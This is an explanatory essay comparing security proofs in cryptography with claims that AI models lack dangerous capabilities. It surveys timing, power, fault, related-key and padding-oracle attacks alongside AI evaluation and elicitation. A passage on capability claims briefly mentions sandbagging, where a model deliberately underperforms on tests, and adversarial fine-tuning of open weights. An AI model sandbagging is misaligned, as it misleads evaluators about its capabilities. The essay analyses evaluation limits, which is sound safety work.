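# Attacks outside the formal adversary model in cryptography and the fragility of bounded AI capability claims

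## What does a claim of security or of limited AI capability promise?

Cryptography is the study of keeping information secret, or protecting it from forgery, while an opponent tries to interfere. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have backed many of their methods with mathematical proofs. Each proof covers a defined class of attackers, and some schemes with correct proofs have failed because a real attacker did something the definition left out. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish claims with similar limits. Before they release an AI model (a trained system such as the language model behind a chatbot), they test it for dangerous skills and may report that these stay below some level. That finding holds for the ways of using the AI model that the testers considered, but other people may have better methods, more money or more time.

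Cryptographers prove a security claim from assumptions, and the proof covers every attacker in the defined class, including those nobody has yet imagined. Evaluators, by contrast, infer a claim of limited AI capability from tests, and they can try only a few of the uses the claim covers.

### The parts of a security proof

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, look back on fifteen years of their own criticism of security proofs and divide the method into four components. The protocol description sets out each step that honest users take, including how they choose parameters, generate keys and check the values they receive. The definitions give the adversary model, which describes what the adversary wants, how it may interact with the protocol and how much it can compute. The assumptions are statements such as that factoring large integers is hard. The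 proof shows that if an adversary succeeded, one of the assumptions would be false. Koblitz and Menezes add that, ideally, someone then tells practitioners exactly what the theorem guarantees.

The usual argument is a reduction. The cryptographer takes a hypothetical program that breaks the scheme and writes a second program that feeds it inputs and uses its answers to solve a problem experts believe to be hard. *Formalization of security* (2026) gives the general pattern: for every adversary against the scheme there is a solver for the hard problem, and the solver's chance of success is an upper bound on the adversary's. The second program usually relies only on the attacking program's inputs and outputs, so the argument applies however the attack works and whether or not anyone has invented it.

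Damgård (2007), in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, defends this method but finds the name "provable security" misleading. Nobody knows how to prove that any concrete problem is hard in the sense required, so the proof shows only that the scheme is secure if an unproven assumption holds. Even if it does hold, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction turns an attack of T steps into a solution of T² steps. The proof then excludes only attacks of fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly a trillion, and an ordinary computer can perform that many simple operations in minutes. An attack of 2⁴⁰ steps may well not exist, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

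### The security game

Cryptographers usually define security as a game. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes a challenger who runs the scheme honestly and an adversary who tries to break it. The adversary may query an oracle, which answers certain requests without revealing the key.

Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, call one version "find-then-guess". The adversary first asks for encryptions of any messages it likes. It then picks two messages of equal length. The challenger secretly chooses one of them at random, encrypts it and hands over the result. After more queries, if it wants them, the adversary guesses which message the challenger encrypted. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the security claim bounds the improvement on one half:

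For every adversary A with running time at most t and at most q queries, Pr[A guesses correctly] ≤ 1/2 + ε.

The most important part of a security claim is that it covers every adversary within the stated resources. Bellare and colleagues define a scheme's security as the best result any such adversary can reach. They count queries separately from running time because an attacker usually finds it harder to obtain genuine encrypted messages than to do more computing.

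Their analysis of counter mode shows how a security guarantee depends on an assumption. Counter mode is a standard way to encrypt long messages with a function that handles one short block at a time. They measure an adversary's success as "advantage", which is zero for blind guessing and one for certainty. If no adversary can tell the block function from a truly random one with advantage above ε′, then no adversary with matching resources can tell counter-mode encryptions apart with advantage above 2ε′. The theorem gives no assurance to a reader who doubts the assumption about the block function.

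Small differences in the game also matter, because a scheme can pass one definition and fail another against adversaries with the same budget. In find-then-guess, the adversary faces a single challenge. In "left-or-right", a stricter game from Bellare and colleagues, the adversary submits a pair of messages with every query, and the challenger encrypts either the left one every time or the right one every time. They also built an artificial scheme that sends a message unencrypted about once in every q uses. This flaw adds an advantage of only about 1/q in find-then-guess. In left-or-right, an adversary with q queries has a probability of about 0.63 of seeing at least one unencrypted message, which reveals which side the challenger is using.

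### A capability claim in the same form

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Under this definition, saying that an AI model cannot do something means that it would not reliably succeed even if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Tests measure performance, so to infer competence evaluators rely on elicitation, the effort to get an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task.

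The simplest form of elicitation is prompting, which means wording the request well. Evaluators can also give the AI model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a scaffold, which is a program around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and retry. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. They can also allow more test-time compute, the computation the model uses while working on a task. They usually count this in tokens, the pieces of text the model reads and writes. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

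With these terms, a bounded capability claim takes the shape of the security game:

A claim of limited AI capability means that the model's success rate on task T is at most τ under every elicitation method in a class E that uses a budget of at most b and access level a.

Here b may be an amount of money, working hours or tokens. Access ranges from sending text through a company's website to holding the AI model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that anyone needs to run or retrain the model independently. Together, E, b and a are the elicitation assumptions.

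OpenAI came close to writing out such a claim in August 2025, around the release of gpt-oss, an AI model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a hostile user and trained gpt-oss further to see how dangerous it could become. In their study, the symbols stand for the following.

| Part of the claim | What Wallace and colleagues supposed or measured |
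|---|---|
| Class E | Further training of the existing AI model, with tools and some scaffolding |
| Budget b | Technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and computing worth a seven-figure dollar sum |
| Access a | Full possession of the weights |
| Task T | Sets of biology and cybersecurity tests |
| Limit τ | The scores of OpenAI o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of capability in both fields |
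| Left out | An attacker able to train a comparable AI model from scratch |

The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's biology tests except one, on which it led by a point. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. Nobody could try every method in E, so Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective training techniques and treated their own team as a stand-in for the strongest attacker in the class. The inference is reasonable as long as no one with a similar budget does better, a condition that gets harder to meet as training methods improve.

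Few claims are this explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of scaling its elicitation to the resources of the actors it worries about, and notes that the developer could say more about what those resources are. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, has a similar gap. Its glossary gives figures for hostile operations by non-state outsiders (about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to one million euros), but its definition of elicitation gives none and refers to the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, objects that a capability claim without its elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

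### Larger classes and failed attempts

The best result over a larger class can only be equal or higher. If E is part of a wider class E′, every method in E is also in E′, and so

max over E ≤ max over E′.

Suppose the best method in E succeeds on 20% of tasks. We can conclude only that the best method in the larger class E′ succeeds on at least 20%, and possibly on all of them. Raising the budget or granting more access enlarges the class in the same way.

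Bellare and colleagues proved counter mode and two related schemes secure against adversaries who may request encryptions. The same paper notes that simple, well-known attacks defeat all three schemes if the adversary may also request decryptions. The theorems remain true because they don't cover that adversary. In the gpt-oss study, the released version scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but it exceeded the human expert baseline after the further training. A capability claim based on prompting the released version would have reflected its refusals.

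A bounded claim is also easier to refute than to support. A single method within E, b and a whose success rate exceeds τ refutes it. If 100 independent attempts with one prompt and one scaffold all fail, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that this method succeeds less than about 3% of the time, because a method with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row in only about one case in twenty. But those attempts give no such figure for a new scaffold. For the maximum over E, the tests give only a lower bound, which is the best score seen so far. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace of the field and describes a claim that an AI model cannot do something as "only as good as the effort spent asking". Researchers disagree about whether extra assumptions can turn test results into a real upper limit.

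Cryptography also relies on failed attempts. Confidence that factoring is hard comes largely from the many capable people who have looked for a fast method and not found one. The reduction concentrates the uncertainty about a scheme's security in one problem that the whole field can study, and confidence that the problem is hard then carries over to the scheme.

### Three ways to fail

**A false assumption.** A security argument can be logically valid but rest on a false premise. Koblitz and Menezes describe several cases in which researchers built a scheme on a new, little-studied problem that turned out to be easy. The designers of one public-key scheme claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning an attack should take at least about 2⁸⁰ steps. Other researchers recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. AI may make such discoveries more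 frequent. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that the standard definitions already include attackers who use AI, since they cover every efficient program. It identifies the hardness assumptions as the concern. As evidence, it cites Anthropic's report of AI-assisted improvements to attacks on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither result compromised a deployed system.

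Claims of limited AI capability also rest on premises. One is that the AI model performed as well as it could on the test. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, makes that premise false, and researchers have already fine-tuned models to imitate the scores of a weaker one. Another premise is that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Wallace and colleagues treat poor results in simulated computer networks as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for real attacks. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about the test that more runs of the same test would not settle.

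A security proof can start from sound premises and still contain an error in its reasoning. In 1994 two leading researchers published a security proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, and a gap in the proof went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable proofs with errors, seven of them published at the field's two most prestigious conferences. Such an error leaves the scheme without a guarantee but not necessarily broken, because someone may repair the proof or find a weaker one that suffices. The authenticated encryption scheme OCB2, however, turned out to be broken. Its designer published it in 2004, the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009, and researchers found practical attacks in 2018.

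Evaluators can reach a wrong conclusion because, for example, they do too few runs, a tool silently fails during the test, or their statistical model is poor. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is always an inference that depends on a theory of what it means to be capable. In their experiments, reported performance changed strongly with the evaluator's modelling assumptions. A patient reader can find an error in a cryptographic proof from the text alone, but may need the transcripts and test software to find an evaluator's mistake.

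A claim's assumptions can hold and its argument can be right while the attacker or user does something the claim never covered. A customer of an AI model can do this with little ingenuity, by writing a better scaffold or paying for ten times the tokens. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance a better effort obtains from the same model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions, so that others can see what nobody tested.

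In cryptography the equivalent is an attack outside the model, which uses information or actions that the adversary model omits. The standard 1984 definition of a secure digital signature requires that nobody can forge a signature on a new message. Koblitz and Menezes describe an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. Alice wins, but before she collects, Bob creates his own key under which her signature is also valid, and he claims the prize. Bob has not forged a signature, so a scheme can meet the 1984 definition and still allow this. In 2015 researchers found an attack of the same type on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues security certificates for websites. The attack would have let someone obtain a valid certificate for any site, and the developers fixed the protocol before deploying it.

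A security proof can also cover a different protocol from the one devices use. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof for a Bluetooth pairing method in which two devices agree on a secret key and their owner compares short numbers on the screens. His version computed those numbers from both coordinates of certain points on a curve, but the Bluetooth standard used only one coordinate. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann exploited the omission of the other coordinate in an attack that gave an intruder the key in a quarter of pairings.

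Other attacks bypass the mathematics. A side channel is information that leaks from a running implementation, such as timing, power use or error messages. In a fault attack, the attacker makes a device compute incorrectly and learns secrets from the wrong output. In a related-key attack, the attacker observes a cipher under several unknown keys with a known relation between them. The find-then-guess game covers none of these attacks, because its adversary sees messages encrypted under one key and learns nothing about the machine that encrypted them. Cryptographers have since tried to include some of the missing information in their definitions. The most prominent attempt is leakage resilience, which means provable security against attackers who also receive a limited amount of information about the secret.

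## How did physical leakage, induced faults and related keys defeat schemes that were secure on paper?

Cryptographers traditionally defined security by assuming that an attacker sees only an algorithm's inputs and outputs. *On the Security of Leakage Resilient Public Key Cryptography* (Brydon, 2012) calls this the black box assumption. But a real chip also takes time, draws current, emits electromagnetic radiation and may make a faint noise, and all of these can vary with the secret it is processing.

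Intelligence agencies knew that cipher equipment could leak secrets through its physical emissions decades before academic cryptographers wrote about it. According to Brydon, a researcher at Bell Telephone noticed during the Second World War that a cipher machine used by the US Army and Navy was radiating the unencrypted text. Bell proposed enclosing the machine almost completely, but this caused overheating and made maintenance very difficult, and the Army's Signal Corps refused it. People then seem to have forgotten the discovery until the CIA made it again in 1951, on the same machine. The National Security Agency tested the rest of its cipher equipment and found that every machine leaked. In the 1980s a former British intelligence officer described such attacks in a bestselling autobiography. Even so, the first paper on them in the cryptographic literature appeared only in 1996, so the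 academic definitions left out a danger that others had already described.

### Timing and power

The 1996 paper was Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. In RSA, a large number N is public, but only the key's owner knows its two prime factors. To decrypt or sign, the owner's device raises a number to a secret exponent and keeps the remainder after division by N. A simple program works through the exponent one binary digit at a time, squaring a running value for every digit and also doing a multiplication when the digit is 1. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved.

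Kocher's attacker knows the inputs and the total time the device took for each one. The attacker guesses a digit of the exponent, works out how long the corresponding step would have taken for each input, and subtracts that from the total. If the guess is right, the remaining times vary less. A wrong guess makes them vary more and spoils every later prediction, so the attacker notices the mistake and can go back. In Kocher's test on a 120-megahertz PC with 250 timings, the correct guess for one position of the exponent left less variation than a wrong guess in about 88% of trials, slightly above the predicted 84%.

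The timing attack recovers the whole secret exponent without factoring N or showing that factoring is easier than experts believed. A theorem about attackers who see only inputs and outputs remains correct, because this attacker also measures how long the computation takes.

Timing attacks are hard to defend against. Kocher notes that compilers, memory caches and the processor's own instructions can reintroduce timing differences that a programmer thought were gone. Random delays give limited protection because the attacker can average them out. In Kocher's example, a device that leaks its key after 1,000 measurements would still leak it after about ten million if it added random delays a hundred times larger than the original variation. Blinding works better. The device multiplies each input by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker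 no longer knows what the device was working on. Kocher adds that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, since someone could design a calculation whose running time still revealed the exponent.

Power use reveals more than timing because it shows what a chip is doing at each moment. Kocher (1998) announced that he and his colleagues had attacked a large number of smart cards this way and found all of them vulnerable. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the full account a year later in *Differential Power Analysis*. Their main example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used cipher with a 56-bit key that scrambles each block of data in 16 similar rounds. All 16 rounds were visible on a graph of one card's power use.

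A single power recording is sometimes enough to break a scheme that has a security proof. The proof for Schnorr's signature scheme assumes that the discrete logarithm problem is hard, and an attacker who sees only the signatures still faces that problem. For every signature, however, the device chooses a fresh secret number and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. In the most obvious implementation, the device does one doubling for each 0 bit in that number, and a doubling and an addition for each 1. Brydon explains that the two operations tend to look different on a power recording, so an attacker can read the number off and calculate the long-term signing key from it with simple arithmetic.

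When the differences in power consumption are too small to see in a single recording, the attacker can use the "differential" method, which applies statistics to many recordings. For DES, the attacker guesses the six key bits that enter one small part of the cipher. Each guess predicts, for every recording, whether a certain bit inside the chip was 0 or 1. The attacker sorts the recordings into two groups by that prediction and compares their averages. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is effectively random and the averages are nearly equal, but if it is right, they differ at the moments when the chip handled that bit. In one measurement, the effect of a single bit was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point, but it was clear after averaging 10,000 recordings.

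Power analysis is so effective because it lets an attacker recover the key in pieces. The last round of DES uses 48 key bits in eight groups of six. An attacker who has only inputs and outputs and tries keys one by one can't easily confirm six bits without the others, and 48 bits have about 280 trillion possible values. With power recordings, the attacker can test each group separately, which takes 64 guesses per group, or 512 in total. Nobody had proved DES secure, and its short key was already a weakness, but the method also works on ciphers with much longer keys. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 different products, and they note that suitable sampling equipment cost less than $400. Brydon thinks such attacks are harder than the equipment price suggests, because attackers must get close to the device, risk detection and often tailor the attack to it.

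Several vulnerable products had already passed a security review. Kocher and colleagues attribute this to reviewers processing their data too naively to get past countermeasures that shuffled the timing of operations. A reviewer's failure to extract a key shows only that one kind of analysis didn't work.

### Manger's attack on RSA-OAEP

RSA-OAEP had a security proof against attackers who submit altered ciphertexts, yet an attack of that kind defeated it. Before encrypting a message with RSA, software pads it with random and fixed data so that the receiver can reject anything malformed. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked the older type of padding by sending a server about a million altered ciphertexts and observing which ones it accepted as well formed. *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002) recounts that RSA-OAEP then became the natural successor because it offered a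 strong guarantee against such attacks. According to the industry standard that adopted it, a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker submits ciphertexts and learns how they decrypt, would be ineffective.

The original proof had the seven-year gap mentioned earlier, but researchers repaired it for RSA. According to Boldyreva's *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, the scheme resists chosen-ciphertext attacks if RSA is hard to invert and the scheme's hash functions, which scramble data into short fixed-length strings, are treated as perfectly random. The reduction is loose, so the guarantee is weak at practical key sizes. However, the attack in Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (2001) does not depend on the gap or the looseness.

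In the security definition, the adversary submits a ciphertext and receives either a message or a refusal, and all refusals look alike. Software that follows the standard can refuse either because the decrypted number is too large for the expected number of bytes or because it fits but fails a later integrity check. An attacker who can tell these refusals apart learns from each one whether the hidden number is above or below a known threshold. RSA also allows anyone to multiply a hidden message by a chosen factor without decrypting it. By choosing the factors well, the attacker can roughly halve the range of possible messages with each answer until only one remains.

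For a 1,024-bit key this takes about 1,100 queries, roughly a thousandth as many as Bleichenbacher's attack needed against the older padding. The attacker recovers the message in a captured ciphertext, but not the private key.

The standard addressed part of the danger by telling programmers to make the two error messages the same. Manger lists ways an attacker could still tell the two failures apart. One message might have a stray capital letter or full stop. A log file might record the detailed cause, and many more people can read the log than can reach the private key. The second kind of failure also takes longer to occur, and one of the later steps processes a label whose length the sender can choose. Manger remarks that with a long enough label, the attacker could measure the difference with a wristwatch. Processing the label involves neither the private key nor the secret message, so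 even a careful programmer would have little reason to worry about it.

Manger considered removing the size check, which would leave attackers no result to observe but would also destroy the property the security proof relied on. A draft of the next version of the standard kept the check and required that neither the error nor the execution time reveal which failure had happened. In practice, the scheme's security therefore depends partly on programmers following an instruction, which the theorem assumes they do. Similar padding attacks later affected the protocols that protect web traffic.

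### Faults

*On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001) describes the fault attack, an idea Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton first published in 1997. They imagine a sealed box that holds a secret key and follows its protocol, except that an occasional hardware error makes it output a wrong value. In the usual definition of a secure signature scheme, the adversary may ask for signatures on any messages but always receives correct ones.

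One fault attack exploits a common shortcut for computing RSA signatures. A device can compute a signature about four times faster by doing the calculation separately for each of the two secret primes and then combining the results. If an error spoils the calculation for one prime, the faulty signature leaves the wrong remainder when divided by that prime but the right remainder when divided by the other. The difference between the faulty and correct signatures is therefore a multiple of the other prime.

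An example with small numbers shows why this is fatal. Let N be 77, which is 7 times 11, and let the correct signature be 25 and the faulty one 47. Both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, but they leave different remainders when divided by 7. The difference between the signatures is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. Finding the largest common divisor of two numbers is easy even when they are too large to factor. Any kind of error works, as long as it affects only one half of the computation. Arjen Lenstra then showed that an attacker who knows the signed message doesn't need the correct signature.

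An RSA signature scheme that always gives the same message the same signature can be provably unforgeable, but if a device uses the Chinese remainder theorem to speed up signing and doesn't check the result, one faulty signature is enough to expose the key. The attacker can use that signature to compute the factors of the modulus easily, even though factoring without it is as hard as before. Other schemes require more faults: Boneh and colleagues estimate about 1,000 faulty signatures for RSA without the shortcut, and about 10,000 faulty runs for an identification protocol by Schnorr.

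The earlier fault attack relied on the algebra of RSA and could not handle the bit-shuffling inside most secret-key ciphers. Biham and Shamir (1996), in *Research Announcement*, introduced differential fault analysis to attack these ciphers. The attacker compares correct and faulty outputs to see how a small error inside the cipher changes the result, which rules out most values for some of the key bits. Under the same assumptions about hardware errors as the RSA attack, they extracted a full DES key from fewer than 200 ciphertexts without knowing the messages. They considered the method applicable to almost every secret-key cipher then in the open literature.

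It was less clear whether anyone could do this to a real device. Boneh and colleagues called their attacks theoretical and thought inducing useful faults would probably cost more than it was worth, since most smart cards have sensors against tampering. Anderson and Kuhn disagreed. Their *Improved Differential Fault Analysis* described an attack on DES that needed fewer than ten ciphertexts and used a type of fault that attackers had already produced in real smart cards. By 2004 Hemme, who worked for the smart-card maker Giesecke & Devrient, had induced single-bit errors in a card running DES and obtained the key material for its first round within a few hours.

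Some faults occur without an attacker causing them. Boneh and colleagues had warned that a rare computer error on a web server could expose its private key to whoever received the faulty value. In 2022 Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues published evidence that this happens, in a paper discussed in *Beware of RSA Fault Attacks* (2022). Transient errors had exposed the private keys of servers using TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, and an observer could obtain such keys passively from recorded traffic.

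The simplest defence is for the device to check each result before releasing it. Verifying an RSA signature usually takes little computation, so the check is worth doing, but it has to work alongside the defences against timing and power analysis.

### When one defence helps another attacker

Timing and power leakage often come from work the device does for a 1 in the key and skips for a 0. A common recommendation is to add dummy steps, so that the device does the same work in both cases and throws away the result it doesn't need. An observer with a clock or a power meter then finds it harder to tell the digits apart.

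Koblitz and Menezes explain how dummy steps can help an attacker who can cause faults. Disturbing the device during a necessary step makes the final output wrong, but during a dummy step the output stays correct because the device discards that step's result. The attacker can therefore find the zeros in the key by seeing which disturbances don't affect the output.

Checking the result before release doesn't solve this, because a device that withholds wrong answers still behaves differently depending on whether the fault changed the result, and the attacker needs only that difference. Dummy steps may not fully prevent timing leaks either. Kocher had already noted in 1996 that always performing the optional multiplication does not make the whole calculation run in constant time, because the time taken by the surrounding steps still varies.

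The Montgomery ladder avoids the obvious dummy step. For each digit of the secret it performs one addition and one doubling, and the digit determines which stored values they act on. This prevents an attacker from reading the secret directly from a power recording, but Brydon describes an attack that uses an identical device whose key is known. The attacker records how that device behaves for different secret digits, then compares the target's recording with these reference patterns. A designer who asks whether a product is "protected" therefore needs to specify which combination of measurements and disturbances it should resist.

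### Related keys

Related-key attacks, the third family, need no physical access, and most of their targets never had a security proof. A block cipher such as DES or its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), scrambles blocks of data under a secret key. Nobody has derived its security from a simpler hard problem. Experts believe that its outputs look like those of a randomly chosen reversible scrambling to anyone who doesn't know the key. Proofs about larger schemes, including the counter-mode theorem of Bellare and colleagues, rely on this assumption.

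The standard definition has one random key, and the adversary may ask for encryptions and decryptions under it. A related-key attacker can also ask for them under other secret keys, such as the first key with certain bits flipped.

Biham's 1993 paper, *New Types of Cryptanalytic Attacks Using Related Keys*, developed related-key attacks and credited Lars Knudsen with discovering them independently. Both researchers looked at the key schedule, the part of a cipher that expands the key into a separate round key for each round. In some ciphers the schedule was so regular that shifting one key's round keys by one round produced the round keys of another key. Adding rounds doesn't prevent the attack, because the pattern continues. With chosen related keys, Biham could break the cipher LOKI89 in seconds on a personal computer. DES was not vulnerable to this attack because its key schedule does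 not shift by the same amount in every round.

LOKI's designers had meanwhile produced a revised version, LOKI91. In *Cryptanalysis of LOKI91*, Knudsen found no workable attack on it by the best-known general technique of the time, but he could shorten an exhaustive key search by almost a factor of four using over eight billion chosen messages. This result was modest compared with Biham's attack on the original.

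Protocols can create related keys, although attackers often never encounter them because users choose keys at random. *Key-Schedule Cryptanalysis of IDEA, G-DES, GOST, SAFER, and Triple-DES* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1996) showed how attackers could exploit related keys in actual protocols. The best-known example is probably WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi networks. *Practical Key Recovery Attacks on AES-256 Variants* (Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues) lists it among the systems attacked through related-key weaknesses. WEP made the key for each packet by joining a public, changing value to a fixed secret, so anyone listening received data encrypted under many related keys.

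*Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) applied the technique to all 14 rounds of AES-256, the version of AES with 256-bit keys. The attack works for every key, whereas an earlier one that year worked for only one key in about 34 billion. The attacker uses four related keys and arranges for differences between them to cancel differences between the messages as they pass through the rounds. This is possible because the AES-256 key schedule mixes slowly, so a small difference in one round key spreads to the others in a largely predictable way.

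The attack requires 2⁹⁹·⁵ encryptions and decryptions, compared with the 2²⁵⁶ keys an exhaustive search would have to cover, so the cipher falls far short of its intended security. Even so, a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 28,000 years to complete the attack. It also requires 2⁷⁷ blocks of memory, or about two trillion terabytes, and all of the encrypted data has to come from the victim's own four keys.

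*Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES Variants* (Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues, 2009) reduced the computation needed for key recovery to practical levels, but only for versions of AES-256 with up to 10 of the full cipher's 14 rounds.

A second obstacle is the relation between the keys. Daemen and Rijmen, who designed the cipher that became AES, argue in *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES* (2012) that this relation is too artificial to count for much. They begin by noting that some relations would give away the key of any cipher, even a perfect one, so an attack that uses them doesn't reveal a weakness in the cipher. Suppose an attacker may see encryptions both under the key with its last bit flipped and under the key plus one. These two keys are the same exactly when the last bit is 0, so comparing the results reveals that bit.

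A fair related-key test must therefore exclude such relations. The 2009 attack defines its relations on the round keys inside AES-256, and Daemen and Rijmen tried to write a general rule that would give an attacker the access this requires. Their first version allowed so much access that about 500 queries exposed 160 bits of key material in any cipher. They could fix the rule only by forbidding certain choices while allowing exactly those the attack needed, which they call contrived.

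Biryukov and Khovratovich agree that related-key attacks may be harder to mount in practice, but they think the attacks still matter because designers want ciphers that people can use in many settings without further analysis. Resistance to related-key attacks was also one of the stated goals for AES. Daemen and Rijmen question whether this resistance should remain a requirement, since dropping it could allow simpler and faster key schedules.

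For ordinary encryption, Daemen and Rijmen have the better argument. A user who generates random, independent keys gives the attacker none of the data the attack requires, so the attack lies outside the adversary model and the assumption about AES-256 under one random key is unaffected. But when someone builds a hash function from the cipher, an attacker may control the input that serves as the key. Some security proofs for such constructions assume that the cipher behaves ideally under every key, including chosen ones. Biryukov and Khovratovich report that practical attacks with chosen keys show AES-256 does not meet that standard, which makes the proofs' assumption false for this cipher.

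### Certified and trusted hardware

Smart-card makers and certification laboratories have spent more than 25 years looking for these leaks and still miss some. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips. Many products contain these chips, including the YubiKey 5 devices that people use to log in to their accounts. One step in Infineon's signing software took a variable amount of time, the type of weakness Kocher described in 1996. Roche recorded a device's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and then calculated its secret key, which would let someone clone the device.

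The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Those evaluations cover side channels, so they included this kind of attacker, which the 1980s definitions did not, but their tests missed the leak. The practical danger was limited because an attacker had to obtain the device, open it and use laboratory equipment costing roughly €11,000. But a main reason to trust the chips had been that expert certifiers repeatedly looked for this type of flaw and found none.

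Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor, meant to keep a customer's program and data secret even from the company that runs the server. Their makers excluded physical attacks from their threat models. In 2025, several academic teams attacked these environments by placing a small circuit between the processor and its memory. One attack, Battering RAM, used about $50 worth of parts against servers with an older type of memory. Another, TEE.fail, cost under $1,000 and worked on newer servers with Intel and AMD processors. It extracted secret keys, including those a server uses to prove to a distant customer that its protection is genuine.

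Both teams exploited the way the processors use AES to encrypt memory, without breaking AES itself. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repetitions. That method would fail the find-then-guess game, because an adversary could request encryptions of both candidate messages in advance and compare them with the challenge. Adding fresh randomness and stronger checks to every block of memory would take up space and slow the system, and the manufacturers judged the simpler method sufficient against attackers who control only software.

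Intel and AMD responded that their protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind, as they had already indicated in published documents. That limit is reasonable for customers who trust the people with access to the building, but many customers choose this hardware so that they don't have to trust the server's operator, whose staff can open the machine.

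## Why were SSH and TLS attacked after parts of them had been proved secure?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects web traffic, and Secure Shell (SSH) protects the connections administrators use to control remote computers. In 2001 and 2002, cryptographers proved that central parts of both designs, or close variants of them, were secure. Other researchers later recovered passwords and other text from working software without refuting either proof. The proofs modeled decryption as a single step that returns either a message or an error, but real software decrypts in several steps, and someone on the network can often tell at which step it stopped.

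SSH and TLS both combine encryption, which hides a message, with a message authentication code (MAC), which lets the receiver detect tampering. The MAC is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it to check that they match. Older versions of both protocols mainly used cipher block chaining (CBC), which mixes each block of text with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The first block has no previous block, so the sender mixes it with a starting value instead.

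### TLS: padding and the timing of errors

A protocol designer has to decide whether to encrypt first or compute the authentication tag first. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, compared the methods used by three protocols. SSL, the forerunner of TLS, computed the tag and then encrypted the message and tag together. IPsec encrypted the message and then computed the tag from the ciphertext. SSH encrypted the message but computed the tag from the unencrypted text. Krawczyk showed that only IPsec's order is safe with every secure cipher and every secure MAC.

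Krawczyk showed that SSL's order could fail by constructing a cipher that is perfectly secret on its own. Before encrypting, it rewrites each bit as a pair of bits, so that flipping both bits of a pair leaves the message intact if the original bit was 1 and corrupts it if the original bit was 0. An attacker can learn the original bit by flipping a pair in transit and watching whether the receiver accepts the message. The tag doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can see when the tag check fails.

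In the same paper, Krawczyk proved that SSL's order is secure with CBC, and he called the implementations then in use "safe". But the theorem covered only messages that fill a whole number of blocks, with a tag exactly one block long and a fresh random starting value each time. Real TLS messages can have any length, so the sender pads the last block, and TLS 1.0 took its starting value from the end of the previous encrypted message.

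Krawczyk had warned that the result was fragile and that a harmless-looking encoding step before encryption could be fatal to security. He had named padding as a common reason for such steps. TLS adds its padding after computing the tag, so the tag doesn't protect the padding.

In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker who learns whether a receiver found the padding correct can use those answers to decrypt a message, much as Manger had done with RSA-OAEP. TLS appeared to be immune because it encrypted its error messages and ended the connection after the first error.

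Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues got around both obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003). A server that found bad padding stopped immediately, but if the padding was good it went on to check the tag, which took longer. The attacker could therefore tell the two errors apart by timing the server's response. The lost connections didn't matter much if the target was a secret that the user's software sent again with each new connection, such as an email password. In a typical setting, an attacker close enough to the server could intercept the password in less than an hour.

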